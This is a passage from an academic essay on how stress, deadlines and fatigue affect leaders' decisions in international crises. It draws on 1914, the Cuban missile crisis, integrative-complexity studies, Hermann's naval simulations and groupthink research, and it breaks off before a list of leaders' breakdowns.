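Before announcing the blockade on 22 October, Kennedy weighed it against accepting the missiles, relying on diplomacy alone, launching an air strike and invading Cuba. He later doubted that "we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did" if they had had to act in the first twenty-four hours.

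In 1962 Kennedy's advisers narrowed their options at first, but widened them again while the danger remained and they were growing more tired. The widening is hard to explain if threat alone causes narrowing. But Kennedy was also lucky that a reconnaissance plane found the sites before the missiles were ready, and that he could deliberate in secret for a week. In 1914 governments were responding to one another's mobilisations within days or hours. Comparing the two crises can't show how much of the difference came from Kennedy's procedure and how much from the extra time he had.

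Even with a week to think, the group left gaps in its analysis. George notes that it had not worked out how a blockade would remove missiles already in Cuba. Accounts of the meetings also hardly discuss whether the Soviet leaders could be made to retreat.

Kennedy was also convinced from the beginning that he had to act, and he had publicly promised in September not to tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba. Like the Kaiser with the Tsar, he believed his opponent could back down. But while the Kaiser simply told the Tsar that it was for him to decide, Kennedy thought it was partly his own responsibility to make backing down easier, and he was prepared to give something in return.

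Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 exaggerated the language of power when they paraphrased the other side's statements and toned it down when they paraphrased their own. The gap grew as the crisis went on. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 did not do this. The slides *War Motives* report a score for messages between governments, calculated as the language of power minus the language of friendship. For Britain and Germany in 1914, the score rose from −8.33 early in the crisis to 3.33 late in it, while for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962 it fell from 10.67 to −10.50.

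### Complexity in crises that did and did not end in war

On the scale for integrative complexity, a score of 1 means the speaker sees only one side of an issue, and 3 means they recognise at least two. Higher scores require the speaker to connect the sides.

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored diplomatic messages from five crises. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the two that ended in war. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, also describe how the scores changed from the early phase of each crisis to its climax:

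| Crisis | Outcome | Complexity towards the climax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agadir, 1911 | Settled | Stable or rising |
| July 1914 | War | Falling |
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | Settled | Stable or rising |
| Korea, 1950 | War | Falling |
| Cuban missiles, 1962 | Settled | Rising |

Five crises are not many, but other studies provide similar evidence. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) scored United Nations speeches about the Middle East and found that the complexity of Israeli and Arab speeches dropped in the months before major wars. Morrison's *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* used a computer to score texts by American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government from the nineteenth century to the twenty-first. Lower complexity went with greater reliance on violence, more hostility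 and more deaths, but it did not significantly predict who started the violence.

Whether low complexity is a sign of stress is less clear. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, found that leaders scored higher for complexity when their state faced grave damage or a threat to its existence. If severe threats cause severe stress, and severe stress lowers complexity, they should have scored lower. Low complexity was associated with more extreme responses, but the association was not independent of how grave the threat was and whether violence had set off the crisis. These findings are a problem for Sawatzky's proposal to use complexity as an independent measure of stress.

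Low complexity could also result from having already decided. Suedfeld and his co-authors report that before a surprise attack, the attackers' complexity falls but the victims' does not. The attackers may be under more stress, since only they know what is coming. But they have also stopped weighing alternatives, so they have less reason to discuss both sides.

The evidence about the missile crisis is mixed. The 1977 study found that complexity rose towards the climax. A later analysis of the documents of Kennedy's inner circle found that it rose while the group weighed solutions, then fell as no settlement appeared and options closed. Suedfeld and colleagues think the fall reflects exhausted mental resources. The exceptions to the fall were John and Robert Kennedy, who by this account were the only members aware of a secret agreement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey later. They had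 lived through the same days as the others but knew of a way out, so perhaps hope mattered more than tiredness. That would fit Janis and Mann's third question. But two people are a very small sample, and it is hard to be sure who else knew about the trade.

The American general Robert E. Lee is another case in which the effects of stress and fatigue can be partly separated. His complexity fell from 4.60 at Antietam, in 1862, to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, in 1864, as his army lost men, energy and supplies. It rose to a new high immediately after he decided to surrender. Someone worn out by years of war does not recover in a day, so the stress of the unresolved war probably explains more of the drop than fatigue does.

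Complex thinking does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Suedfeld and his co-authors point out that Chamberlain's thinking at Munich was fairly complex, but Hitler, whose thinking was not, outmanoeuvred him.

### Did the officials mean what they wrote?

An official who writes that his government has no choice may believe it, or he may be preparing to blame someone else. Before Britain declared war, Berlin rushed out a White Book of diplomatic documents. Part of the book's title, according to an essay from the policy institute CIRSD, was *How Russia and Her Ruler Betrayed Germany's Confidence*. Claiming to have no choice can also be a bargaining tactic. If a government convinces its opponent that it can't turn back, the opponent has to give way or accept a war.

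Holsti acknowledged that leaders may have political reasons to make such claims, especially in papers meant for the public. But he said that the most private documents, which circulated only within each decision group, did not differ materially from the whole set on the findings he reported. His examples of these private documents were the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams and the minutes of Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official. He also argued that the monarchs were not merely bluffing, since their generals did mobilise.

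The Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams are good evidence because he had little reason to deceive himself in them. Crowe's minutes are weaker evidence, since an adviser writing to his superiors is usually trying to persuade them.

Complexity researchers have tested the same objection by comparing public and private papers. If leaders simplify only to impress an audience, their public statements should become simpler before a war while their private ones do not. Suedfeld and his co-authors count two studies that found such a difference and three that did not. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, one of the two, found that private statements were significantly more complex than public ones. Anyone who read only Kennedy's speeches would therefore underestimate how carefully his group was thinking.

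Holsti's 1972 book also compares the hostility in the 1914 documents with financial indicators, including stock prices, gold flows and wheat futures. This is a sensible check on hostility, because investors were risking their own money. But it can't check how leaders saw their options, because financial data don't show whether they thought they had a choice.

### Mobilisation plans and earlier decisions

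Leaders may also have seen few options because they had few. Holsti himself names rigid mobilisation plans as one reason leaders in 1914 saw only one alternative. The Russian government wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but its generals objected that no such plan existed. In Berlin, the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east. Moltke answered that "an army of a million cannot be improvised", and that it could advance only according to plan, strong in the west and weak in the east.

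In both capitals, political leaders came up with a more limited option at the height of the crisis, and the soldiers told them it was impossible. Stress had not stopped the leaders from searching for alternatives. Staff officers had narrowed the options years earlier by preparing only one way to mobilise. The generals may have exaggerated the difficulty of the alternatives, but the leaders had no time to prepare a new plan.

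Some officials also removed options on purpose. After the Tsar had given in and ordered general mobilisation, his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the chief of staff to issue the orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, so that the Tsar couldn't change his mind. Sazonov was in a hurry, but he seems to have been aware of the alternatives.

The political scientist Jack Levy reaches a similar conclusion about the crisis as a whole. He judges that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and their domestic problems. Leaders had limited room for manoeuvre, and less as the crisis went on. If that is right, even a calm, accurate observer would have reported fewer options in the final week. Holsti's counts therefore don't show whether leaders reported fewer options because they were frightened or because fewer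 remained.

A more radical objection is that leaders had made up their minds long before. Holsti quotes Theodore Abel, who argued in 1941 that governments choose war far in advance of the fighting, after carefully weighing their chances, and never because of emotional tension. Herwig, in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, likewise describes the decisions of 1914 as deliberate, made by small groups of men for practical purposes. On this view, a leader who wrote at the end of July that he had no choice was justifying a decision he had already made.

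Abel's claim is too strong for at least some of the people involved. The Kaiser thought on 28 July that the reason for war had gone, and the Tsar wavered until his advisers browbeat him. The claim fits Conrad better. He ordered mobilisation a day ahead of schedule in case his emperor had second thoughts. Different people in the same government had probably decided at different times.

Coding a group's arguments is one way to get closer to what it actually compared. In *Strategy Choices of Foreign Policy Decision Makers*, Gallhofer and Saris turned the reasoning of Dutch officials in 1914 into decision trees. A version of satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough without looking for the best, best described the officials' choices. People also satisfice when they are calm, so a short comparison is not in itself a sign of stress.

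Attempts to measure time pressure in other crises have not always worked. McCormick (1975), in *Decisions, Events and Perceptions in International Crises*, coded public Israeli statements from around the wars of 1967 and 1973, hoping to measure the traits that Hermann had studied in simulations. His index of perceived threat rose sharply several days before both wars and explained 82 per cent of the variance in the outbreak of violence about five days ahead, but his measure of time pressure was not sensitive enough to be useful. Israeli leaders may still have felt time pressure, since a government has good reasons not to announce its deadlines in public. Holsti's finding about time came from diplomatic papers and private notes, so it may be hard to repeat where researchers have only speeches.

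## Hermann's simulated crises

Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that combines danger, short deadlines and surprise, and he wanted to know how each affects a group's decisions. He could not separate their effects in historical cases such as the last week of July 1914, when they occurred together, so he had people act out crises in which he controlled all three.

### Why Hermann turned to simulation

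Hermann's book *Crises in Foreign Policy* (1969) begins with Truman's decision to fight in Korea in 1950 and Kennedy's decisions over Cuba in 1962. Both cases had all three traits, so comparing them can't show how either group would have behaved under the same threat with more time.

Researchers had many real crises to study. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told senators that the world had seen forty-seven between 1961 and mid-1966. But Hermann points out in a 1969 essay that a researcher who uses existing case studies to test a new hypothesis may find that the original author left out necessary information or used important terms in a different sense.

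He therefore borrowed a model from psychology, in which the crisis is a stimulus and the decision is the response. An experimenter can then vary the stimulus and see whether the response changes. This requires threat, time and surprise to be features of the situation as well as impressions in the leaders' minds, and Hermann argued that they are. A situation is threatening to the extent that it obstructs the group's goals. Its decision time is how long it lasts before it becomes a different situation. Its potential for surprise depends on how often similar events have happened and whether the group has a plan for them.

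Suppose two teams are running the same imaginary country and receive the same ultimatum, but one has ten minutes to reply and the other has an hour. If the hurried teams regularly propose fewer options across many such pairs, the deadline is the likely cause. Havron and Blanton (1977) made a similar case to the Pentagon's research agency in *Simulation for Crisis Management*. They argued that the American crisis organisation has so many interacting parts that it is often hard to tell which of them led to a given performance.

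### Petty officers running imaginary countries

Hermann used the Inter-Nation Simulation, which the political scientist Harold Guetzkow and colleagues had developed. Players govern imaginary countries. They divide national resources among consumption, investment and arms, and negotiate, trade or fight with the other countries. Set formulas determine the domestic effects, including whether the leaders stay in office.

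Nobayashi (野林) describes the set-up in *国際危機研究の枠組*, a Japanese research note on the book. In the autumn of 1963 Hermann ran the simulation eleven times at the US Navy's Great Lakes training centre, with 325 petty officers as players, or about thirty to a run. Each government had a central decision-maker (the leader) and ministers for domestic, foreign and military policy. Hermann intended his instructions to produce two working pairs in each government, the leader with the domestic minister and the foreign minister with the military one. Judging by the number of written messages, only the leader and the domestic minister formed a pair, and communication converged on the leader.

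Each run had seven periods, and in the last of them Hermann introduced situations based on his cube of threat, time and awareness. He followed the players' decisions through their written messages, recordings of their discussions and questionnaires after the periods. He then used statistical tests to check 26 hypotheses about how groups decide in a crisis.

Thirteen of the hypotheses held and ten did not. For the other three, different records of the same decisions, such as the messages and the questionnaires, produced different results.

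### Fewer people in charge, but not clearly fewer options

These are the predictions that bear most directly on search and on the deciding group:

| Predicted change in a crisis, compared with a non-crisis | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Less search for information to define the situation | Not confirmed |
| Less search for different kinds of solution | Inconsistent |
| Fewer alternative solutions identified | Inconsistent |
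| Fewer people exercising authority over the decision | Confirmed |
| More frequent agreement on which national goals are affected | Confirmed |
| Less confidence that the decision will protect those goals | Confirmed |
| More search for support for the decision | Confirmed |
| More communication within the government | Confirmed |
| More communication with other governments and outside actors | Not confirmed |

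So the simulation did not settle whether a crisis reduces the number of options. It also did not confirm that players looked for less information about what was happening, though they may have.

The results on options are hard to reconcile with the claim, which Shapiro and Gilbert regarded as well established, that people consider fewer alternatives the more pressed for time they feel. One possible explanation is that Hermann's crises combined a deadline with a threat. He expected the threat to motivate people to search for options and the short time to cut that search off, and if both effects are real, they could partly cancel out. Another possible explanation is that his sources recorded different things. A tape of a meeting captures the options people mention aloud, while a questionnaire may also capture ones they thought of but didn't mention.

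Nobayashi is less cautious. He sets Hermann's findings against Theodore Abel's claim that governments never choose war out of emotion, and thinks they contradict it. But of the three hypotheses he cites, on the search for solutions, the number of solutions and confidence in the decision, only the last was confirmed. Losing confidence in a risky decision is also a reasonable response to a crisis.

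The clearest finding about the group itself is that fewer people exercised authority, as threat rigidity theory later predicted. The simulations do not clearly support the theory's other prediction, that information arrives through fewer channels. Communication inside the governments increased, and Shapiro and Gilbert report that the players noticed the increase. The few people making decisions could easily have been overloaded with messages rather than cut off from them.

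Petty officers are used to a chain of command, so they may have handed the decision to a few people sooner than a group of professors would have. But naval habits can't be the whole explanation, because the study compared crises with non-crises, and the same sort of players took part in both.

The groups agreed more often about which goals were at stake, but trusted their decisions less. Janis would not have expected groupthink to produce this combination, because in his theory agreement makes people feel safe. But the theory is about close-knit groups, and players assigned to govern an imaginary country may not have become close-knit. They could also have agreed on the goals while disagreeing about what to do.

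### Quarrels, short lists and the readiness to act

Hermann also supposed that in ordinary times a government is often held back from acting because it has searched too little, has only a few proposals, has members who are quarrelling, or has left the decision to a small group. He predicted that each of these would be less likely to prevent action in a crisis, but none of the four predictions held.

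The prediction about quarrels concerned affective conflict. In earlier work on committees, Guetzkow and a colleague had used that term for clashes over people's personal needs, and "substantive conflict" for disagreement over the task. Hermann's hypothesis was about whether quarrels get in the way less during a crisis, not whether they become more or less common. The type of conflict matters for the options a group considers because, on Shapiro and Gilbert's reading of the research, groups that disagree about the task propose creative alternatives more often, while personal conflict makes a group less effective.

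In a crisis, the simulated governments were more likely to take hostile actions against whoever had started the situation, and less likely to take cooperative ones. They were also more likely to take exploratory actions, so they were still trying to find things out. The third inconsistent result was whether they were more likely to act at all in a crisis.

A few of the thirteen confirmations may be due to chance. If all 26 hypotheses had been false, tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still have confirmed one or two of them. The teams within a run also reacted to one another, so the 325 players in the eleven runs provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest.

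### Which conditions have to be present

Hermann's main hypothesis was that high threat, short time and surprise all have to be present together. The simulation supported a looser version. According to Nobayashi, high threat was the core trait, but it needed only one of the other two with it. Groups facing high threat with short time, surprise or both decided very differently from groups in the other five types of situation.

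A deadline alone therefore did not make a team behave as it would in a crisis if the decision was unimportant, and neither did a grave danger that the team had foreseen and had plenty of time to deal with. The result also weakens Hermann's case for not counting the Berlin blockade as a crisis, since high threat and short time should have been enough to make it one. It fits his later decision to drop surprise as a necessary condition. But the result concerns the decision process as a whole, and Hermann's measures gave conflicting results on the number of options.

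Nobayashi reports an objection from Thomas Halper, who suggested that surprise might be a proxy for another factor. Leaders who have foreseen an event may still decide as people do in a crisis if they feel trapped, or compelled by their own earlier decisions. Feeling this way is close to believing that one has no choice, and here it would be a cause of crisis behaviour. None of Hermann's 26 hypotheses includes a measure of it.

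Researchers have since studied the same conditions in real events. Bolton (2001), in *Pas de Trois*, studied surprise in combination with threat and decision time in American foreign policy from 1945 to 1994. Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined 81 cross-border crises and found that policymakers' perceptions of urgency and surprise helped shape how they made decisions. This Hermann is Margaret Hermann, a political psychologist who had worked with Charles Hermann on simulations since the early 1960s.

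### Games with real countries

In 1969 James Robinson and the two Hermanns published a chapter, *Search Under Crisis in Political Gaming and Simulation*, which extended the question of search from the Inter-Nation Simulation to political games. In a political game, teams represent real governments and discuss a crisis that the organisers set out in a scenario, as Mandel (1977) explains in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*. The Inter-Nation Simulation uses imaginary nations and is more structured and quantitative.

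Each format makes up for a weakness in the other. Someone playing the Soviet Union draws on their beliefs about it, which makes the discussion richer but may also supply a ready-made list of options. Players in an imaginary country have no such list and no history or department to defend. If the search for options narrowed under crisis conditions in both formats, the result would be harder to attribute to the rules of one of them.

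### Replaying 1914

Hermann and Hermann (1967), in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, tried to find out whether a simulated crisis resembles a real one by basing a simulation on a real crisis. They ran it twice with students at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961, two years before the navy runs.

The Hermanns disguised the crisis so that the students would respond to the situation rather than to what they remembered from history lessons. The students received an invented international history, statements of their country's policies, sketches of the people they played and disguised versions of the 1914 diplomatic messages. The Stanford group that included Holsti supplied its document collection. The simulation included five nations but left out Serbia.

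The Hermanns chose which officials to include based on their influence on events and how much biographical material existed. They included Philippe Berthelot, who had no formal authority to commit France, because he was running the foreign ministry while the president and premier were away in Russia, and the acting minister was a novice who relied on him. Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary was old and recovering from a serious illness, so the Hermanns included Conrad, the chief of staff, in his place, alongside the foreign minister.

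The personality sketches had weaker support than the rest of the study. The Hermanns drew the officials' traits from small samples of text and did not check whether a second coder would find the same ones. Coders agreed fairly well on the players' own statements, at 0.82 for hostility and 0.83 for remarks about capability.

The disguise also partly failed. When asked afterwards which historical events the simulation resembled, some players picked the First World War, although most ticked several events. Six of the nine messengers, who carried communications and saw more of the simulation as a whole, noticed the likeness. Near the end of one run, a messenger seems to have mentioned it to several players. A student who realises that the simulation is based on July 1914 may try to avoid the war, or may think the purpose of the exercise is to start it.

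The Hermanns presented the study mainly as a trial of a way to evaluate simulations, and they hesitated to publish it. Two runs can't show how probable war was in 1914. Fifty would at least let researchers estimate how often students in the officials' position reached the officials' decisions, and whether giving them another week changed that.

### Young players, low stakes and short days

The great advantage of a simulation is that the researcher sets the deadline and the danger, and can record the meeting as it happens. Mandel's evidence suggests that using petty officers and students instead of cabinet ministers may matter less than one would think. He compared professional games at the RAND Corporation and MIT with student games at Yale, which he had modelled on a CIA exercise about islands disputed by China and Vietnam. The results were similar, and among the students, experts and non-experts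 also played alike. But similar behaviour in a game does not show that students or officials would behave that way in a real crisis.

Senior officials and military officers sometimes play in crisis games. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Kennedy and was then serving Johnson, and General Curtis LeMay took part in Pentagon games about bombing North Vietnam. Mandel says the games ended with the unexpected conclusion that bombing would have little effect. More recently, the Hoover Institution reports that players in a series of crisis games have included former heads of state, ambassadors and senior officers.

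Even with better players, a simulation has low stakes, because players can lose only a simulated war and their families are not in danger. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, a RAND study by Averch and Lavin (1964), used three games about imaginary European crises to compare decisions and the escalation of violence in games with those in real crises. This comparison is a useful check on outcomes, but it doesn't measure how frightened the players were. The low stakes probably matter most for Hermann's inconclusive results. If severe fear makes people stop searching, a simulation that causes only mild anxiety could miss the effect, or even show people searching harder.

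Fatigue is almost entirely missing from the simulation, which compresses days of diplomacy into hours, so players can be short of time without being short of sleep. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes one exception among teaching exercises, an annual simulation at the Patterson School of Diplomacy in Kentucky that puts students under stress and deprives them of sleep. The school would need to give the same scenario to a rested group to learn how the lost sleep affected students' decisions.

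In a 1988 essay on nuclear strategy, *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, Hermann argued that a crisis can improve decisions, because the best-qualified people drop their other work and senior officials can overcome the usual bureaucratic obstacles. He added that fatigue can be expected to have an effect as the crisis continues, but his own simulation had not tested this.

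## Comparisons of past crises and participants' accounts of exhaustion

Hermann's petty officers faced deadlines, but unlike many leaders in real crises, they had no war to fear and no long nights at work. Researchers have compared many such crises to see how well governments decided, and some participants have described their own exhaustion or someone else's.

### Brecher's case studies

For every crisis they studied, Brecher and his colleagues asked how decision-making changed as stress rose: whether leaders looked for more information, whom they consulted, who made the decisions, and whether they searched for and evaluated alternatives more or less carefully. For Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973, Brecher tested 23 hypotheses that researchers had drawn from earlier cases, and the evidence supported more than two-thirds of them.

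That score describes crisis behaviour in general, so it can't show whether Israeli ministers considered fewer options. Hypotheses about crises include harmless changes, such as leaders sending more messages, as well as harmful ones. A government could therefore behave as most of the hypotheses predict and still make good decisions.

George cites the project's early volumes as evidence that the quality of decisions often stays the same or improves in a crisis. They cover Israel in 1967 and 1973, the Berlin blockade, American decisions in three Middle Eastern crises, and the Soviet response to the Prague Spring of 1968. But he also mentions a separate study by Stein and Tanter, who thought the quality of Israel's decisions before the 1967 war was rather mixed.

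As George warns, the volumes neither confirm nor refute the inverted U, because nobody had measured the leaders' stress directly. They are even less informative about fatigue, because Brecher's team inferred stress from how leaders saw the danger, the chance of war and the time available, none of which shows how much the leaders had slept.

### Faulty procedures and bad outcomes

Brecher's colleagues wrote a detailed history of each crisis. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, instead scored 19 crises in which an American president and his advisers had to decide what to do. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, dates these crises to 1947–1973.

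For each crisis, the researchers counted how many of seven faults appeared in the decision process. The faults, such as surveying too few alternatives or making no contingency plans, are failures to meet Janis and Mann's seven criteria. Outside experts then rated each crisis's effect on vital American interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with more faults tended to have worse outcomes on both.

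A very difficult crisis could cause both careless procedures and bad outcomes, so the pattern doesn't show that one causes the other. If an ally collapses overnight, the president has little time to survey alternatives and probably has no good ones. Hindsight could also produce the pattern. According to Esser, Herek and colleagues scored the faults and the outcomes independently, so a coder's view of the outcome should not have affected the count of faults. But the historians whose books they relied on knew how each crisis had ended, and a historian explaining a failure looks harder for mistakes than one describing a success.

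Herek and colleagues tested whether faults go with bad outcomes, but not whether fear, haste or exhaustion causes the faults. All 19 cases were crises, so there was no calm group to compare them with. A year earlier, George had pointed out that an investigator who lists the tasks a policy process should perform, and then looks for tasks done badly, can't tell whether stress, rivalry between government departments or something else was responsible.

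### The dispute over the missile crisis

Two years later, David Welch, then at Harvard, criticized the study, focusing on its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence. He thought this undermined their conclusions, and he also questioned their criteria for a good decision process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) defended their work in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, accusing Welch of "major errors" in the subtitle.

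Welch had good reason to worry about the sources. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the earliest insider accounts of the crisis portrayed a heroic president and his brother forcing the Soviets to back down, and later memoirs did less to polish Kennedy's reputation but still claimed victory. Those accounts also played down the secret understanding about American missiles in Turkey. A coder who trusted them could easily misjudge which options the president was considering.

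One disputed case can't overturn a pattern across 19 crises. A more serious concern is that if the missile crisis was scored wrongly, the scores for the other crises may be even less accurate, because historians knew less about them.

A single score may also not suit the missile crisis, since Esser describes a reanalysis in which McCauley divided it into two decisions. Kennedy's group first concluded quickly that it needed a tough military response, and McCauley classed this decision as groupthink. The group then considered carefully what form the response should take, and chose the blockade. Of the eight conditions on McCauley's list that favour groupthink, six were present for the first decision and five for the second, so the discussion improved even though the conditions hardly changed.

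Fatigue is unlikely to explain the hasty decision, because the group made it at the start, when its members were relatively fresh. The later discussion was careful but narrower, because the group had already decided whether to use military pressure at all.

A leader in Kennedy's position wants to avoid both war and the loss of prestige that comes with giving in, but any policy that serves one aim endangers the other. *Rationality at the Brink* (1978), an article on failures of deterrence, argues that Kennedy suppressed this conflict by thinking of the situation in a way that made the two aims seem compatible. If he did, his group could have compared several options and still have left out the hardest trade-off among them.

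### Stress or the structure of the group

Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow, both political scientists, went on to look for the causes of the faults. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, returned to the same 19 crises and found five conditions that went with faulty processes:

- the group had no tradition of impartial leadership;
- it had no tradition of methodical procedures;
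- its members overestimated the group;
- they were closed-minded;
- they felt pressure towards uniformity.

Some conditions that Janis had expected to matter, such as similar backgrounds among members and a recent failure, showed no such relationship. Schafer and Crichlow concluded that faulty decisions come from leadership style, established procedures and habits of group behaviour. The findings on leadership and procedure are more convincing, since a president sets these up before a crisis begins. Closed-mindedness is harder to separate from the fault it is supposed to cause, because a closed-minded group handles information selectively more or less by definition.

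Schafer and Crichlow (2002) tested stress and deadlines more directly with a new set of cases. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, they coded 31 foreign policy decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 experts to rate the results. Situational factors, including stress and time constraints, made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the groups processed information. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to the outcomes.

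Schafer and Crichlow's 2010 book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, expanded the sample to 39 cases from nine administrations. Fulton (2010), in a review titled *Group Thinking*, reports that they examined eleven features of the situation, including the level of threat, and that only one was statistically significant. With eleven tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

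Tetlock and colleagues reached much the same result using a different method. Esser reports that they compared descriptions of ten historical cases with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilance, then estimated which conditions led to which. Faults in the organisation's structure and procedures strongly predicted that members would seek agreement too early. A provocative situation and a close-knit group predicted this only weakly.

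*Decision-Making during National Security Crisis* (Beckner, 2012) adds the Kennedy administration's early decisions on Vietnam to the usual contrast between the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers had months and years to think about Vietnam, but they still decided badly.

All this counts against the simple claim that stress and haste ruin decisions. There are three reasons not to dismiss stress altogether, though.

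The samples are so small that a moderate effect could go undetected. With 31 cases, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If stress made decisions somewhat worse, with a true correlation of 0.2, Schafer and Crichlow would probably not have detected it.

Stress could also harm decisions by changing the group. Suppose a president who feels threatened stops inviting the officials who usually disagree with him, and the smaller group then overlooks an option. In a statistical model that includes both the threat and the group's structure, the harm will appear as an effect of the structure, although the threat caused it. Hermann's simulation gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since fewer people exercised authority in the simulated crises.

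The last reason is that the coders worked from published case studies, which usually record the danger and the deadline but seldom how frightened a particular minister was or how long he had slept. A minister's exhaustion could be strongly related to his judgment even if the situation is only weakly related to the quality of decisions, because some ministers in the same situation may have slept while others didn't.

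Fulton notes that Schafer and Crichlow examined only one side, as they acknowledged, although the adversary's decisions also affect how a crisis ends. This limitation affects every study that rates outcomes, because a government can deliberate carefully and still lose to an opponent that deliberated better or was stronger.

### Urgency and surprise in 77 crises

Hermann and Dayton studied how policymakers made decisions rather than rating the outcomes, so their work bears more closely on the range of options considered. They compared cases by how policymakers had perceived the event that set off the crisis. Policymakers saw a high threat in 77 of the 81 cases, so Hermann and Dayton dropped the other four and sorted the rest by perceived urgency and surprise.

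| Time | Event | Cases | Developed options | Built on earlier decisions | Had one dominant view of the problem | Authority moved to the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Surprise | 15 | 71% | 71% | 100% | 61% |
| Short | Anticipated | 7 | 45% | 12% | 92% | 67% |
| Extended | Surprise | 16 | 83% | 33% | 75% | 67% |
| Extended | Anticipated | 39 | 65% | 18% | 83% | 46% |

Policymakers under time pressure developed options less often than those with more time, whether they had anticipated the event (45 against 65 per cent) or not (71 against 83 per cent). They also developed options less often when they had anticipated the event, presumably because they already had a plan to follow. Officials who expected Hurricane Katrina, for example, had a plan for evacuating New Orleans by car and followed it without exploring other ways to get people out.

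These opposite tendencies may help explain why Charles Hermann's simulation gave inconsistent results on options. His full crises combined a short deadline, which seems to discourage the search for options, with surprise, which seems to encourage it.

The percentages measure how often policymakers developed options, but not how many or how different they were. In the cases that were both urgent and surprising, 71 per cent of the groups built on their own earlier decisions, far more than in any other situation. All of them also settled on one dominant way of seeing the problem. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, the phrase "attack on America" stuck at once. A group can list several responses to an attack without asking whether it should treat the event as something else, such as a crime. Even a long list may then consist mostly of variations on one idea.

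The study also gives some support to the view that group structure matters more than the situation. Groupthink was about as common in the least dramatic situations (53 per cent), which policymakers had anticipated and had time to handle, as in the urgent surprises (50 per cent). Hermann and Dayton suspect that it took different forms, with a dominant leader directing the group in the urgent cases and people of equal rank wanting to remain part of the group in the slower ones.

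These numbers should be read with some caution, and the contrast between 45 and 65 per cent is suggestive at best. Graduate students wrote the case studies, although a working group discarded about 30 per cent of them as inadequate and pairs of trained coders scored the rest. Hermann and Dayton also used a lenient significance threshold of .10. The row for urgent events that policymakers had anticipated covers seven cases, but no whole number out of seven comes to 45 or 92 per cent, so those percentages must be based on some other count, which the article does not explain.

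Many of the cases are also quite unlike a war cabinet's deliberations. They include the Bhopal chemical spill, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and South Korea's preparations for the year 2000 computer problem. Because Hermann and Dayton sorted the cases by how policymakers saw the event at the beginning, their results can't show how a group that started with energy and several options was working ten days later.

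### What participants remembered

Historians rely mostly on participants' accounts for evidence of fatigue. Theodore Sorensen, one of President Kennedy's closest advisers, wrote in 1964 that the missile crisis had shown him "how brutally physical and mental fatigue can numb the good sense" of normally articulate men. Robert Kennedy, in a memoir published in 1969, wrote that the pressure brings out unsuspected strengths in some people, while "for others the pressure is too overwhelming".

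Sorensen and Kennedy seem to be describing the same meetings, but Sorensen blames tiredness while Kennedy blames pressure. Kennedy also says that pressure helped some people, which fits the idea that moderate stress can improve performance, or that people differ in how much they can take. In these passages, neither man names anyone or identifies a decision that suffered.

In 1984, a high official from the Kennedy administration told George that two important members of the president's advisory group had been unable to cope. They had become quite passive and stopped fulfilling their responsibilities. Their condition had been very noticeable, so others had taken over their duties.

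The testimony has obvious weaknesses. George's informant spoke more than twenty years after the event and did not name the two people. Sorensen and Robert Kennedy both had the president's reputation to protect, and Kennedy also had his own. They had little reason to invent a weakness in a group they admired, but stories of sleepless nights also make its success look more heroic. The accounts probably establish that people were exhausted and that some performed badly, but not that exhaustion caused the bad performance, since everyone in the group was also afraid of nuclear war.

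Kringlen's *The Myth of Rationality in Situations of Crisis* quotes a story from Robert McNamara, who stayed on as defence secretary under Johnson, that at first sounds like further evidence. Shortly after seven one morning in June 1967, a duty officer told McNamara that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to talk to the president over the hotline, which nobody had used before except in exercises. McNamara telephoned Johnson, who was "groggy and sleepy" and asked what he should say. McNamara suggested replying that the president would be down in twenty minutes, and said he would bring in the secretary of state.

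Johnson was groggy because he had just been asleep, not because he had gone without sleep. A leader who has just woken up needs only a few minutes to recover, but one who has been awake for two nights needs to sleep. A short delay was a simple remedy for Johnson, because the twenty minutes gave him time to wake up and get advice, though he might not have had that long with a missile warning.

Fear and haste can also do damage without fatigue, in a crisis too short to exhaust anyone. Kringlen quotes Senator Charles Percy's account of a false alarm at the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air defence command. Percy said that panic broke out and that the alarm must have lasted about six minutes, though it seemed like hours.

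### Breakdowns with several possible causes

George collects several cases in which a leader or senior adviser broke down or came close to it. Writers on crises often cite such stories as proof of what strain does to decision-makers, but fatigue is only one possible explanation for each:

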